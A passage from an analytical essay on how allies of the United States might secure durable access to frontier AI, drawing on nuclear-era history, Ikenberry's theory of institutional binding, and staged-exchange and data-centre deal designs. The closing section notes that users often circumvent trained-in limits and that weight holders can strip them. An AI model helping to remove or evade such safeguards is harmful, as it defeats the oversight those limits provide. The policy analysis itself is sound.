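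A year later, in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and promised that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing information about atomic weapons even with Britain.

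This looks like the worked example, but the theory explains only part of what happened. American power had grown enormously, Britain had little left that the Americans needed for their weapons work, and the United States broke a promise it had less reason to keep. But Roosevelt and Churchill had also kept their agreements secret, and McMahon later said that Congress would have acted differently if it had known of them. The discovery of a Soviet spy among the British scientists in early 1946 had also made sharing look dangerous. A public treaty ratified by the Senate might have fared better, though the Senate might not have ratified one.

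Britain still had some leverage because the wartime arrangements gave it a claim on half of the Congo's scarce uranium ore, which the United States needed. In January 1948 Britain gave up its share of the ore for two years, and its right to veto American use of the bomb. In return it received information on a limited list of subjects, which did not include how to build a weapon. This was much less than the United States had promised in 1944.

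Full cooperation returned only after Britain had built its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which convinced many Americans that their country could not keep duplicating its allies' work. Congress amended the law in 1958 to allow the sharing of weapons information, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July. The agreement has lasted more than six decades.

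The promise of 1944 did little to bring this about, but the knowledge Britain gained while cooperation lasted helped. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and some of them went on to build Britain's. Congress cut off new information in 1946, but William Penney, who led the British project, could still use what he had learned. An ally bargaining over AI might similarly value a place for its engineers in an American laboratory this year more than a promise of access in ten years.

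Most middle powers could not regain access as Britain did, by reaching the frontier on their own. One mid-sized state could afford Britain's programme, but a frontier AI programme costs far more. The AI frontier also keeps moving. An atomic bomb built in 1952 was still a powerful weapon in 1957, but a country that took five years to match today's best AI model would probably still be far behind.

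### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the world's third-largest arsenal. It agreed to transfer them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

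Critics of early deals worry about exchanges like this one, in which Ukraine gave up something it could never get back in return for promises about how stronger states would behave forever. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach. Ukraine had wanted security guarantees, but American officials offered only "assurances", because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight. The signatories agreed to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about the commitments. Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, and Russia did not attend.

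It is harder to say that Ukraine should have refused, because its alternative was poor. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the missiles without a costly effort to take control of them, which both Russia and the United States would have opposed. Ukraine also received and kept fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling the missiles. Like Britain, it could rely on what the other side delivered early but not on what it promised for later.

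The United States and Britain did not break their promises the way Russia did. They had promised little, and after 2022 they gave Ukraine far more help than the memorandum required. An American ally today is also in a better position with the United States than Ukraine was with Russia, because allies share many interests and the stronger one has usually wanted the weaker one to prosper. The closest parallel to Ukraine's case is therefore the promise not to coerce that Davidson wants from the United States. A middle power that permanently gave up a chokepoint in exchange for such a promise would be repeating Ukraine's trade. If it agreed instead to supply chips year by year, it could still withhold them later.

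Both of these promises are famous because a stronger state broke them, so they can't show how often strong states keep their word to partners who have lost their leverage. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can gain by accepting limits early. If he is right, strong states may keep such promises more often than these cases suggest.

### Reputation and law

A leader that no longer needs its allies' goods may still care about its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty in which the great powers cap the compute used to train AI. If they had no technical means of shutting down one another's chips, he expects they would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, which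 is uncertain. In the worked example, after the shift, the leader gets 96.5 units a period with a deal and 95 without one. It would lose only 1.5 units a period if these allies never trusted it again, so it would not give up 31.5 to keep their trust. It might if a breach also drove away other partners whose cooperation it still needed.

International law is unlikely to add much to this, because a strong state can often withdraw from a treaty after a notice period instead of breaking it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, naval forces, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mainly set out what happens when a state wants to leave. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a Cold War limit on missile defences, after giving the required six months' notice.

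The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a state withdraw, in narrow circumstances, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Allies could weaken that excuse by stating in the agreement that they expect the leader to pull far ahead and that the terms apply if it does. Washington would still have its reasons for wanting to leave. Whether contracts or technology could deter it from leaving is a separate question.

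### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if governments work on them beforehand. One reason it gives is that nobody yet knows who will win. It compares this to a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. A government that might lose has a reason to want protection for the loser, but that reason disappears once the government knows it has won.

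Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that the winner of a race between two rivals would get 95 and the loser 2, and that they could agree in advance on 65 for the winner and 35 for the loser. A government with an even chance of winning can expect 48.5 on average without the agreement and 50 with it, and the agreement also removes the risk of getting almost nothing. But if it thinks its chance of winning is 80 percent, it can expect 76.4 without the agreement and only 59 with it. A government that cared only about the average would sign only if it put its chance of winning below about 52 percent, though one that dreaded defeat would sign even if it thought its chance was somewhat higher.

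The United States may already be too confident to sign on those terms. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. But the contest would also depend on factories, energy and armed forces, so American officials could reasonably remain unsure who would win.

The argument doesn't extend directly to middle powers. Canada isn't in the race, so it already knows it won't win. It would gladly accept a deal that gives the loser 35, but it has no chance of winning to give up in exchange. The United States and China could therefore insure each other against defeat and leave Canada out, or even agree to divide influence over countries like it.

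Middle powers can still gain from the uncertainty in other ways. They can ask for something in return for their help while the outcome is in doubt, as in Davidson's plan. They could also benefit from a rule that the rivals wrote to protect themselves, if it were worded generally enough. For example, a ban on using AI to disable another state's nuclear forces would protect France as well as China, but a promise of equal access for "the parties" would not help a country that hadn't signed.

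American politicians face a similar uncertainty at home, since neither party knows whether it will control the government when AI becomes decisive. A party that expects to lose an election has the same reason as de Figueiredo's legislators to write limits on the president that are hard to repeal. Companies that fear the next administration might support such limits too. If the limits also covered the power to cut off foreign customers, allies would benefit, and the rule would have American defenders who could vote and go to court, which Britain's secret agreement lacked in 1946.

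A government that is unsure of winning the race might sign an agreement, but it would lose that reason to comply once it had won. The winner in the example could then take 95 instead of the agreed 65. MacAskill and Moorhouse's practical suggestions are less vulnerable to this problem than a promise alone. They want governments to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries now. Moving a chip factory out of Japan would take a future president much longer than repudiating a promise.

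## Whether the leader gains by accepting rules early

The United States has accepted limits on its own power when no other country could have forced it to. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. These agreements gave weaker states some say over American policy. If a state at the height of its power will accept such limits by choice, allies may have less to fear from a broken promise than Ukraine's experience suggests.

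The best-known explanation is in Ikenberry (2000). *After Victory* compares winning a major war to receiving a windfall. The winner can use its new power to dominate weaker states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build an order that they accept willingly. To win that acceptance, it must persuade them that it will neither exploit nor desert them. Ikenberry thinks it can do this through institutional binding, which means accepting rules and joint bodies that limit its later use of power. In return, the weaker states agree to rules that suit the winner.

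Ikenberry calls an order constitutional to the extent that it limits what a winner can do with its advantage. A party that loses an election can accept the result because it expects to compete again. Similarly, a weak state can accept losing a trade dispute if the loss doesn't put everything else at risk. A middle power would want an AI agreement to give it that kind of security.

### How binding works

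The leader first has to reassure the others by giving something up. In the 1940s the State Department wanted free trade almost everywhere, while the British and other Europeans feared another depression and wanted governments to keep more control. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) describes how the United States put financial pressure on the Europeans, most openly through a loan to Britain in 1946. The United States still moved far from its original proposals to reach a settlement they could support.

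Weaker states also want a voice in later decisions. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that France and Italy supported a single European currency partly to gain what he called "voice opportunities". By the late 1980s Germany's central bank in effect set interest rates for much of western Europe, and France and Italy had no vote in its decisions. A European central bank would give them a vote. They had little monetary independence left to lose, so even a small say in joint decisions was an improvement.

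According to Ikenberry, allies have a similar voice inside the American political system. They elect no members of Congress, but their diplomats and companies can lobby it, and a president who shares power with Congress has trouble changing course abruptly. The export order of June 2026 suggests that this informal access is of little use in a rushed decision, since Washington cut off allied users without seriously considering them. A formal right to object before such an order took effect would have been more useful.

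The rules must also be hard to leave. NATO's members have built bases, commands and war plans around one another, and a member that left would have to spend heavily to replace them. Leaving tends to get harder as armies and companies organise themselves around the rules, so an institution can outlast the circumstances that produced it.

In return for accepting rules, the leader gets an order that is easier to maintain and lasts longer. The defence scholar Kori Schake argues that because the United States accepted the rules that bound others, fewer states organised against it, and it seldom had to impose those rules by force. Institutions designed at the leader's peak can also go on favouring it after its power fades. In a 1948 memorandum that Ikenberry quotes, George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, observed that the United States had about half the world's wealth and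 6.3 percent of its people. He thought the country's real task was to find a pattern of relationships that would let it keep that position.

### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry compares three postwar settlements that differed in the size of the leader's advantage and the kind of states involved. He thinks a bigger advantage makes a binding agreement more likely, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more to fear without rules. He also thinks democracies can make more believable promises, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and no single person can easily reverse them.

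Britain was the leading state after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, but it dealt mostly with monarchies. A proposed general guarantee of security failed mainly because the governments couldn't make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander's personal enthusiasms. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, Woodrow Wilson wanted ambitious new institutions, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. In 1945 the American advantage was far larger, and the main partners were democracies or were becoming democracies under occupation. The United States built more institutions than any previous leading state.

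Three cases can't establish much, especially when one of the explanations rests on a president's personality. The Soviet threat also gave the United States and its allies a reason to cooperate after 1945, whatever institutions they had. Ikenberry therefore relies heavily on what happened after that threat ended. The American lead widened in the 1990s, yet Germany and Japan stayed in their alliances and did not arm themselves against the United States.

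He even credits Western institutions with helping Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, because those institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, a declining power accepted a large shift peacefully in part because of rules. Many Russians would answer that NATO then expanded eastwards at their expense.

### Whether the rules restrained anyone

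Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts the central idea of Ikenberry's book, that institutions can bind a leading state. A strong state can break free when enough is at stake, which is when weak states most need protection. In 1956 the United States refused to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. In 1971 President Nixon announced that he would visit China without consulting Japan, his most important ally in Asia. These cases show that alliances did not stop Washington from ignoring its allies, but ignoring allies is much less serious than attacking or coercing them.

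The treatment of West Germany is better evidence for the sceptics. In the late 1940s British and French leaders did not trust a purely European organisation to restrain Germany once it had recovered and rearmed. They wanted the United States involved, so they relied on a stronger power instead of rules. Allies of a state with a decisive advantage in AI would have no stronger power to turn to.

Patrick Porter, in a paper for the Cato Institute, disputes the history. He argues that the United States never bound itself by the system's rules, and stretched or broke them while building the order its admirers remember. Both his account and Ikenberry's can be partly true, because the United States could treat Germany and Japan with restraint while overthrowing governments in Latin America. A middle power would therefore need to know which group it would belong to once the leader no longer needed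 it.

John Mearsheimer goes further in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), arguing that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have almost no independent effect on what states do. If he is right, an AI agreement would last until power shifted and then change to match. Many realists like him expected NATO to weaken after the Cold War, so its survival is a problem for their view. But the United States still gained from the alliance and gave up fairly little for it, so NATO's survival doesn't prove that its rules bound the United States against its wishes.

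Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, questioned whether weaker states' consent to an institution shows that they benefit from it. He argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states sometimes join institutions that leave them worse off, because stronger states can go ahead without them. The United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, which threatened to put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage in their biggest market. On Gruber's account, Mexico then joined a three-way agreement even though its leaders would have preferred to have neither deal. In a hypothetical case, a country might gain 50 with no agreement, 30 if others sign without it and 40 if it joins them. It would join, but would still be 10 worse off than with no agreement.

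American AI policy could work this way. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, whose details the White House presented at a summit in India in 2026. The program will integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology, offer new financing, and send volunteers to help public services use AI. These benefits give partners reasons to join but don't limit what Washington may do afterwards. If Japan and India signed up, South Korea might feel it had to follow. Gruber's argument therefore gives allies a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on superintelligence, since they can influence the terms of a club more easily before it exists.

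### A leader that expects to stay ahead

Ikenberry's theory is a problem for the closing-window argument. The United States gave weaker states generous terms in the 1940s, after it had won the war and when they had little to bargain with. If winners generally did this, allies could let the United States win the AI race and expect a similar settlement afterwards.

But the American government of 1945 had good reason to think that its lead would shrink as Europe and Japan recovered. In Ikenberry's account, a leader accepts limits partly to secure arrangements that will still favour it when it is weaker. AI might remove that motive, because a government that expected a lasting decisive advantage would not need to insure against future weakness. Some people in the industry hope for something close to such an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's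 chief executive, on using AI to give democracies an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

An invented example shows how much depends on this expectation. Suppose a leader that dominates its allies takes 90 units per period while it leads but spends 15 on enforcement, leaving 75. A leader that accepts rules gets 70 and spends nothing on enforcement. If the lead ends after ten of twenty periods, a leader that dominated its allies then gets 30 per period, while one that built institutions others still accept gets 50.

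| Leader's total over twenty periods | Lead ends halfway | Lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dominates throughout | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Accepts rules and keeps them | 1,200 | 1,400 |

Accepting rules raises the leader's payoff by 150 if its lead ends and lowers it by 100 if the lead lasts, so the leader should accept them if it thinks its chance of losing the lead is above 40 percent. If enforcing domination lowered its payoff by 25 each period, the rules would be the better choice even for a leader that was certain to stay ahead. If AI-run surveillance and weapons cut that loss to 5, the leader would prefer the rules only if it thought its chance of losing the lead was above 86 percent.

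In the same example, suppose the leader could accept the rules now and abandon them without penalty after ten periods if it learned that its lead was permanent. It would get 1,450 in that case, and accepting the rules would be worthwhile if the chance of decline were above 25 percent. An easy exit thus makes the leader more willing to sign, but its allies lose their protection if the lead proves permanent, which is the situation they were worried about.

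American officials can't yet know which column of the table describes their position, because China might catch up or the advantage might prove smaller than enthusiasts expect. The motive Ikenberry describes should therefore still have some influence in Washington, but it will have less if the lead starts to look permanent. This supports middle powers asking for agreements early, even though Ikenberry's own cases come from the aftermath of victory.

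### Reasons that apply before the leader wins

A leader in an unfinished race has other reasons to accept rules. It may need support against its rival, as the United States did in the Cold War, and it may need the chips and machines its allies make. An ally can ask for rules in return for either.

The leader may also want to avoid being attacked. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might strike data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals still believed they could win the race. On these assumptions,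 both sides would be better off if neither raced, provided each could verify that the other was not racing.

Patell and Guest apply similar reasoning to restraint by a state that already has the technology. A war to stop the United States would do the country extreme harm even if it was likely to win, so reassuring its adversaries would serve its own interests. The reassurance wouldn't have to be permanent, because a rival that expected to catch up in ten years would need to feel safe only until then.

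The Dutch government can't use this argument on its own behalf, since nobody expects it to bomb an American data centre. It could still benefit from a settlement between the United States and China, because many of the chip factories an attacker might want to destroy are in Taiwan and South Korea, and other allies depend on them too.

The risk of lost sales gives allies a more direct way to win American support for rules. The Atlantic Council reports fears in Europe and elsewhere that Washington could shut down AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement, and says these fears are increasing support for domestic suppliers. It argues that the United States would gain more from a mixed system of American and allied technology, partly because allies are strong in areas where it is weak, such as chipmaking. American companies would then have a reason to support credible limits on shutdowns, which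 would help them sell. But the pressure was mild in early 2026, when discrimination against American suppliers in public contracts was still mostly a future risk.

All these reasons could persuade the United States to sign an agreement, but they would be much weaker reasons to stay after it had beaten its rival, replaced its suppliers and made itself safe from attack. By then the allies would be depending on how much the United States stood to lose by leaving.

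### Leaving and staying in 2025 and 2026

The recent American record suggests that many international agreements and bodies are easy to leave. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum listed another 66 international bodies that the United States would leave or stop funding, including the UN's main climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. When Congress approved WHO membership in 1948, it allowed for withdrawal on condition that the United States gave a year's notice and paid its dues. The government gave the notice but left with dues unpaid.

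The United States could also expect to be let back in. It had left the Paris agreement before, in November 2020, and rejoined within four months under a new president. In the Asia Experts Forum interview *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry suggests that other states can keep such institutions working without the United States in the hope that a later administration will return. That is sensible for a health organisation, but the expectation of being let back in makes leaving easier. Keeping an agreement going would also do little for a country that relied on American models, because an access agreement provides nothing once the United States has left.

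The memorandum did not withdraw the United States from the bodies that matter most to American power. These include the IMF, where the United States holds about a sixth of the votes and can block major decisions that require an 85 percent majority. They also include NATO, which the United States could not leave without giving up bases and influence across Europe. The IMF case fits Mearsheimer's view that institutions reflect power, while the NATO case fits Ikenberry's view that a leader will stay in an institution when it would lose a lot by leaving.

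A state can also stay in an institution without keeping to its rules. The United States remained in the World Trade Organization (WTO) but has blocked appointments to its appeals body since before 2020, so a government that loses a case can avoid a final ruling by appealing. In 2025 it raised many tariffs far above the limits it had agreed to there. Although the United States had belonged to NATO since 1949, in January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European members, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, to make Denmark hand over Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, and the alliance, falling share prices and the prospect of European retaliation may each have contributed.

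This record weakens Ikenberry's claim that binding is especially reliable among democracies. The United States chose to begin dismantling the order while it was still much stronger than any of its allies. Ikenberry (2019), looking back at his book, already described the first Trump administration as making a "radical assault" on the order. Gordon (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, reports a growing consensus among Americans that the order is dead, though he thinks the United States depends on it and can restore it. If he is right, a later government may again see a gain in accepting rules, but an ally that signs today can't count on that.

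### Binding the next president

Even if a country expects to lead forever, its president will change, so a party that fears losing an election has a reason to write lasting limits on the president. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system that let the United States dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over Americans, which would make such a party even keener to write those limits. Congress, the courts, state governments and the opposition would all have something to lose, even if no foreign rival ever caught up.

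A president might also distrust their own future judgement or that of later officials. Patell and Guest warn that a government's intentions can change as its personnel change, or as domination comes within reach. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Voters might care more about a promise to allies, but a limit that also protected American companies or voters would probably have stronger defenders.

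In the fight over tariffs, for example, American importers had money at stake and the right to sue, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The WTO, which was supposed to protect foreign exporters, had achieved nothing comparable. Trump then turned to other trade laws, so the ruling only slowed him down.

Domestic limits on AI may not protect foreigners. A law against using AI to spy on Americans could leave a president free to use it against Canadians. Allied and American interests overlap more when the US government wants to cut off a company's foreign customers, because allies would lose access and the company would lose revenue.

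Congress has already passed one such limit for the benefit of allies. In 2023 it barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state, was one of the measure's two main sponsors. No court has tested the law, and it doesn't require a president to defend anyone. But Joe Biden, who had no wish to leave NATO, was in office to sign it. A president who wanted the freedom to leave could have vetoed it.

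## Terms that could survive a shift in power

Congress could protect allies' access to AI with a law like the one on NATO, but a later Congress could repeal it. A term can outlast a large shift in power only if the leader would still lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or if the ally has already received the benefit before the shift.

A penalty can hold the leader to a term only if the penalty depends on what the leader does later, as Patell and Guest show in their model of promises to adversaries. Money spent at the outset is gone whether or not the leader keeps its promise, so it doesn't affect that later choice. A government planning aggression would gladly spend the money to keep its rivals calm while it grew stronger. An expensive gesture of goodwill is therefore weak evidence of how the leader will behave. But an ally can still benefit from one, since a hall full of chips is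 useful to Canada whatever the donor's motives.

### Payment in advance

An ally can ask for its benefits now, as hardware, technology or training, so that it doesn't have to trust any later president to deliver them. But most of what it receives will become outdated.

Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) puts the average economic life of AI processors at three to five years. If Canada received chips equal to a tenth of the American stock, and the American stock then tripled every year while Canada's stayed the same, Canada would have less than half a percent as much compute as the United States after three years. A copy of today's best model would fall behind too. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, points out that a country can't stockpile AI capability. It can store chips and old models for an emergency, but not the work of a model that nobody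 has built yet.

Skills and finished work last longer than access to a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Once engineers fix such a flaw, it stays fixed even if Britain loses access to the model that found it. An ally that expected only two good years of access might do best to spend them on such work. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to keep enough technical capacity at home to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI, so they still have options if the terms get worse.

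An ally notices at once if a delivery fails to arrive and can withhold its own side of the bargain until it does, but it may take longer to notice that what it received no longer matters. Its engineers could check by running the same tests on their own systems and the newest American ones, as long as they have access to both.

An ally that is about to lose its leverage has good reason to ask for benefits up front. Taiwan has more reason to do so than the Netherlands, because TSMC's Arizona factories are already growing, while the Netherlands will probably still have something to withhold in the 2030s.

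### Exchange in stages

An ally with lasting leverage can reduce its risk by dividing the deal into small parts. Suppose South Korea agreed to exchange $12 billion of memory for access worth the same amount over three years. Shipping all the memory first would put the full $12 billion at risk. South Korea would risk very little if it shipped $1 billion worth each quarter, only after American companies had provided that quarter's access.

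The order of delivery matters most at the end of an agreement. If South Korea shipped first in each quarter, Washington could take the last shipment and provide nothing in return. A fixed end date therefore favours whoever delivers last. Patell and Guest notice a similar weakness in deposits, because a state can wait until it has its deposit back and then break its promise.

An ally also needs enough warning to respond, so the notice period for ending its access should be at least as long as its own threat takes to work. Withholding Korean memory chips would hurt within months, but withholding Dutch lithography machines might take a year or more to do so. If Washington could end access on three months' notice, Dutch firms would suffer for most of a year before the Dutch response had much effect. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty limiting AI development, partly because companies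 have built a frontier data centre in about that time. Nearly three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods. Four months might be enough for South Korea, but the Netherlands would need much more.

Allies may also hesitate to stop shipments, even when they have good reason to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed a similar problem with a mechanism called snapback. As Patell and Guest describe it, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could work the same way: shipments would stop unless the ally's government certified each quarter that it had received its access. Washington would still press the ally to sign the certificate, but the ally would no longer have to take the first hostile step.

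Leicht worries less about outright refusal, which would be easy to see, than about throttling, in which an exporter quietly supplies less. An AI company could plausibly say that it needed the chips to train its next model or serve American customers. Oil exporters have similarly blamed technical problems when they wanted to sell less. "Access to frontier AI" is therefore too vague for a contract. The ally should specify which models it will receive, how soon after their American release, how much computing time it will get and at what maximum price, and then measure what it receives.

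A staged exchange lasts only as long as the leader wants the next delivery. South Korea could track American orders for its memory chips and the growth of Micron's factories to see when that might end. If both suggested that the United States would need far less Korean memory within two years, South Korea should ask to receive the access it still expects sooner.

### Compute for access

Under Leicht's compute-for-access proposal, an ally would trade sites and cheap electricity for guaranteed access. This would give the ally control over something the American company had already paid for. If the company broke its promise, Leicht expects it would lose what it had spent on a data centre that no longer had power. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he described the standard as parity with the American commercial market, so a model on sale to firms in the United States would also go on sale in every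 country that had built a data centre for its developer.

Faster permits and grid connections may be a better offer than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They valued an American one at about $10 billion over its life. Doubling its electricity price cut that value by $441 million, while opening a year late cut it by $543 million. In their model the loss rises in proportion to the price, so even free electricity would add only about $441 million. They stress that such figures are tentative but advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising energy.

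A host country can't take back a fast permit once the data centre is running, but it can still cut off the power. It could therefore offer fast permits to attract the company and use its control of the electricity to enforce the contract.

Suppose a company opens a 100-megawatt data centre in Canada. Its chips will earn $6 billion, spread evenly over four years, and the building and grid connection are worth another $1 billion. If Canada cut off the power and stopped the chips from leaving, the company would lose whatever remained of that $7 billion. But American customers might pay more than Canadians for the same computing time. If breaking the contract to serve them brought in an extra $300 million a year, the company would gain $1.2 billion over four years. These numbers are invented, but estimates by Phillips-Robins and his co-authors suggest they are plausible.

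| $ billion | At opening | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss if Canada cuts the power | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Company's loss if others bear 80 percent | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Company's gain from breaking the contract | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the company bears the whole loss, it has a reason to keep its promise until shortly before the end of the fourth year. Canada could extend this period by requiring the company to replace a quarter of the chips every year, which would eventually keep between about $3 billion and $5 billion at stake.

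But an AI company often doesn't bear the whole loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Anthropic is paying for a large expansion. Investors are lending roughly $35 billion for the chips, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion in loans is paying for the data centres, and Google has agreed to provide similar support if the operator, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* reports that OpenAI has arranged to use capacity in Malaysia that belongs to another company, Firmus. If Malaysia cut off the power, Firmus would suffer first, and OpenAI's loss would depend on its contract.

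Because others would bear four-fifths of the loss in the example, the company would have no financial reason to keep its promise after eight months. Before Canada relies on a data centre as security, it should therefore find out who would lose money if the site were switched off. It could require the AI company itself to guarantee the debt, or make the owner of the building a party to the access agreement. Lenders would probably charge more to finance a site that the government might switch off.

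### When the government overrides the company

Now suppose the US government orders the company to stop serving Canadians, and that disobeying would cost the company $50 billion in American business. The company would obey even on opening day, when obeying could cost it $7 billion. Its lawyers might also argue that a government order excuses the breach. To rule out that argument, the contract would have to let Canada cut off the power whenever access stopped, no matter who caused it.

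The company would still have up to $7 billion at stake in the contract, which would give it a reason to ask Washington for an exemption. Leicht considers this lobbying the main benefit of making deals with companies instead of with the US government. He thinks officials grant narrow exemptions for allies fairly readily if someone with access to them has a reason to ask. A contract for a gigawatt of capacity would put ten times as much money at stake, and officials would probably take the company's request more seriously.

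Reed objected that AI companies would be powerless in a real crisis, which is when an ally would most need access. Leicht answered that commercial parity is insurance against economic discrimination. He reasons that if a model is safe enough to sell to almost any American firm, Washington can't have a very strong security case against selling it to allied firms. He concedes that more sensitive models would require shared security standards as well as data centres. Parity also doesn't protect allies when Americans lose access, as they did after the June order.

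His distinction makes sense, but it leaves the most valuable access poorly protected. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Washington chooses customers one by one even at home, there may be no general American market in which a Canadian firm could claim equal treatment.

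Britain's experience supports both men in part. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure. That month the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. In October Narayan announced that testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

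Reed could point out that the companies apparently complied with the White House. Leicht could reply that Britain seems to have won an exemption within weeks, without threatening any data centres. But British testing helps American companies find dangerous flaws, so Washington had little reason to keep blocking it. A British bank that wanted the same model to compete with American banks would find it harder to argue for access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

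In Patell and Guest's version of the idea, the US government puts the assets at risk, rather than a company. Washington would keep many AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If Washington broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States would never need the chips back, which avoids the problem of a deposit with a return date.

The deposit would have to grow with the American economy, or it would soon be too small to matter. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to deal with the host and the country it was attacking at the same time. Once the United States could build compute at home as fast as it wished, neither a company's data centre nor a government's deposit would protect anyone much.

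### Limits built into AI systems and institutions

Since a very strong leader might not care about any penalty, Patell and Guest also consider ways to make an attack harder. A limit that protected every country's sovereignty would cover Canada as well as China.

One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers intend their AI to behave. Developers train the AI to follow these documents. If this worked perfectly, the AI would refuse an American president's order to plan the takeover of a neighbouring country. In practice, users often find ways around such training, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove it. Patell and Guest think the specification would still be a useful signal, because someone would at least have to decide to remove the principle.

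Limits in the hardware might be harder to remove. Engineers have proposed chips that enforce rules about what they can run, which could stop a developer from giving an AI certain dangerous capabilities. They think the chips could take several years to develop. Finke mentions a related proposal in which the members of a treaty hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would be valuable to an ally because its key would still work if the leader found another supplier. Finke treats this as a hopeful case and assumes that no such keys will be available.

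Some weapons could also have built-in limits, such as a device that disables a missile over an ally's territory. The device would only have to detect its location, which is far easier than determining who started a war. But the ally would need to know that the United States had no missiles without the device.

All these technical limits are hard to verify. An ally would have to check that the models it knew about still had their restrictions and that no secret models existed without them. The second check might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. Even an AI that refused to plan an attack could help with research that later led to new weapons. It might also help build a successor without restrictions, unless it insisted on passing on its own. Nobody knows how to make an AI do that reliably.

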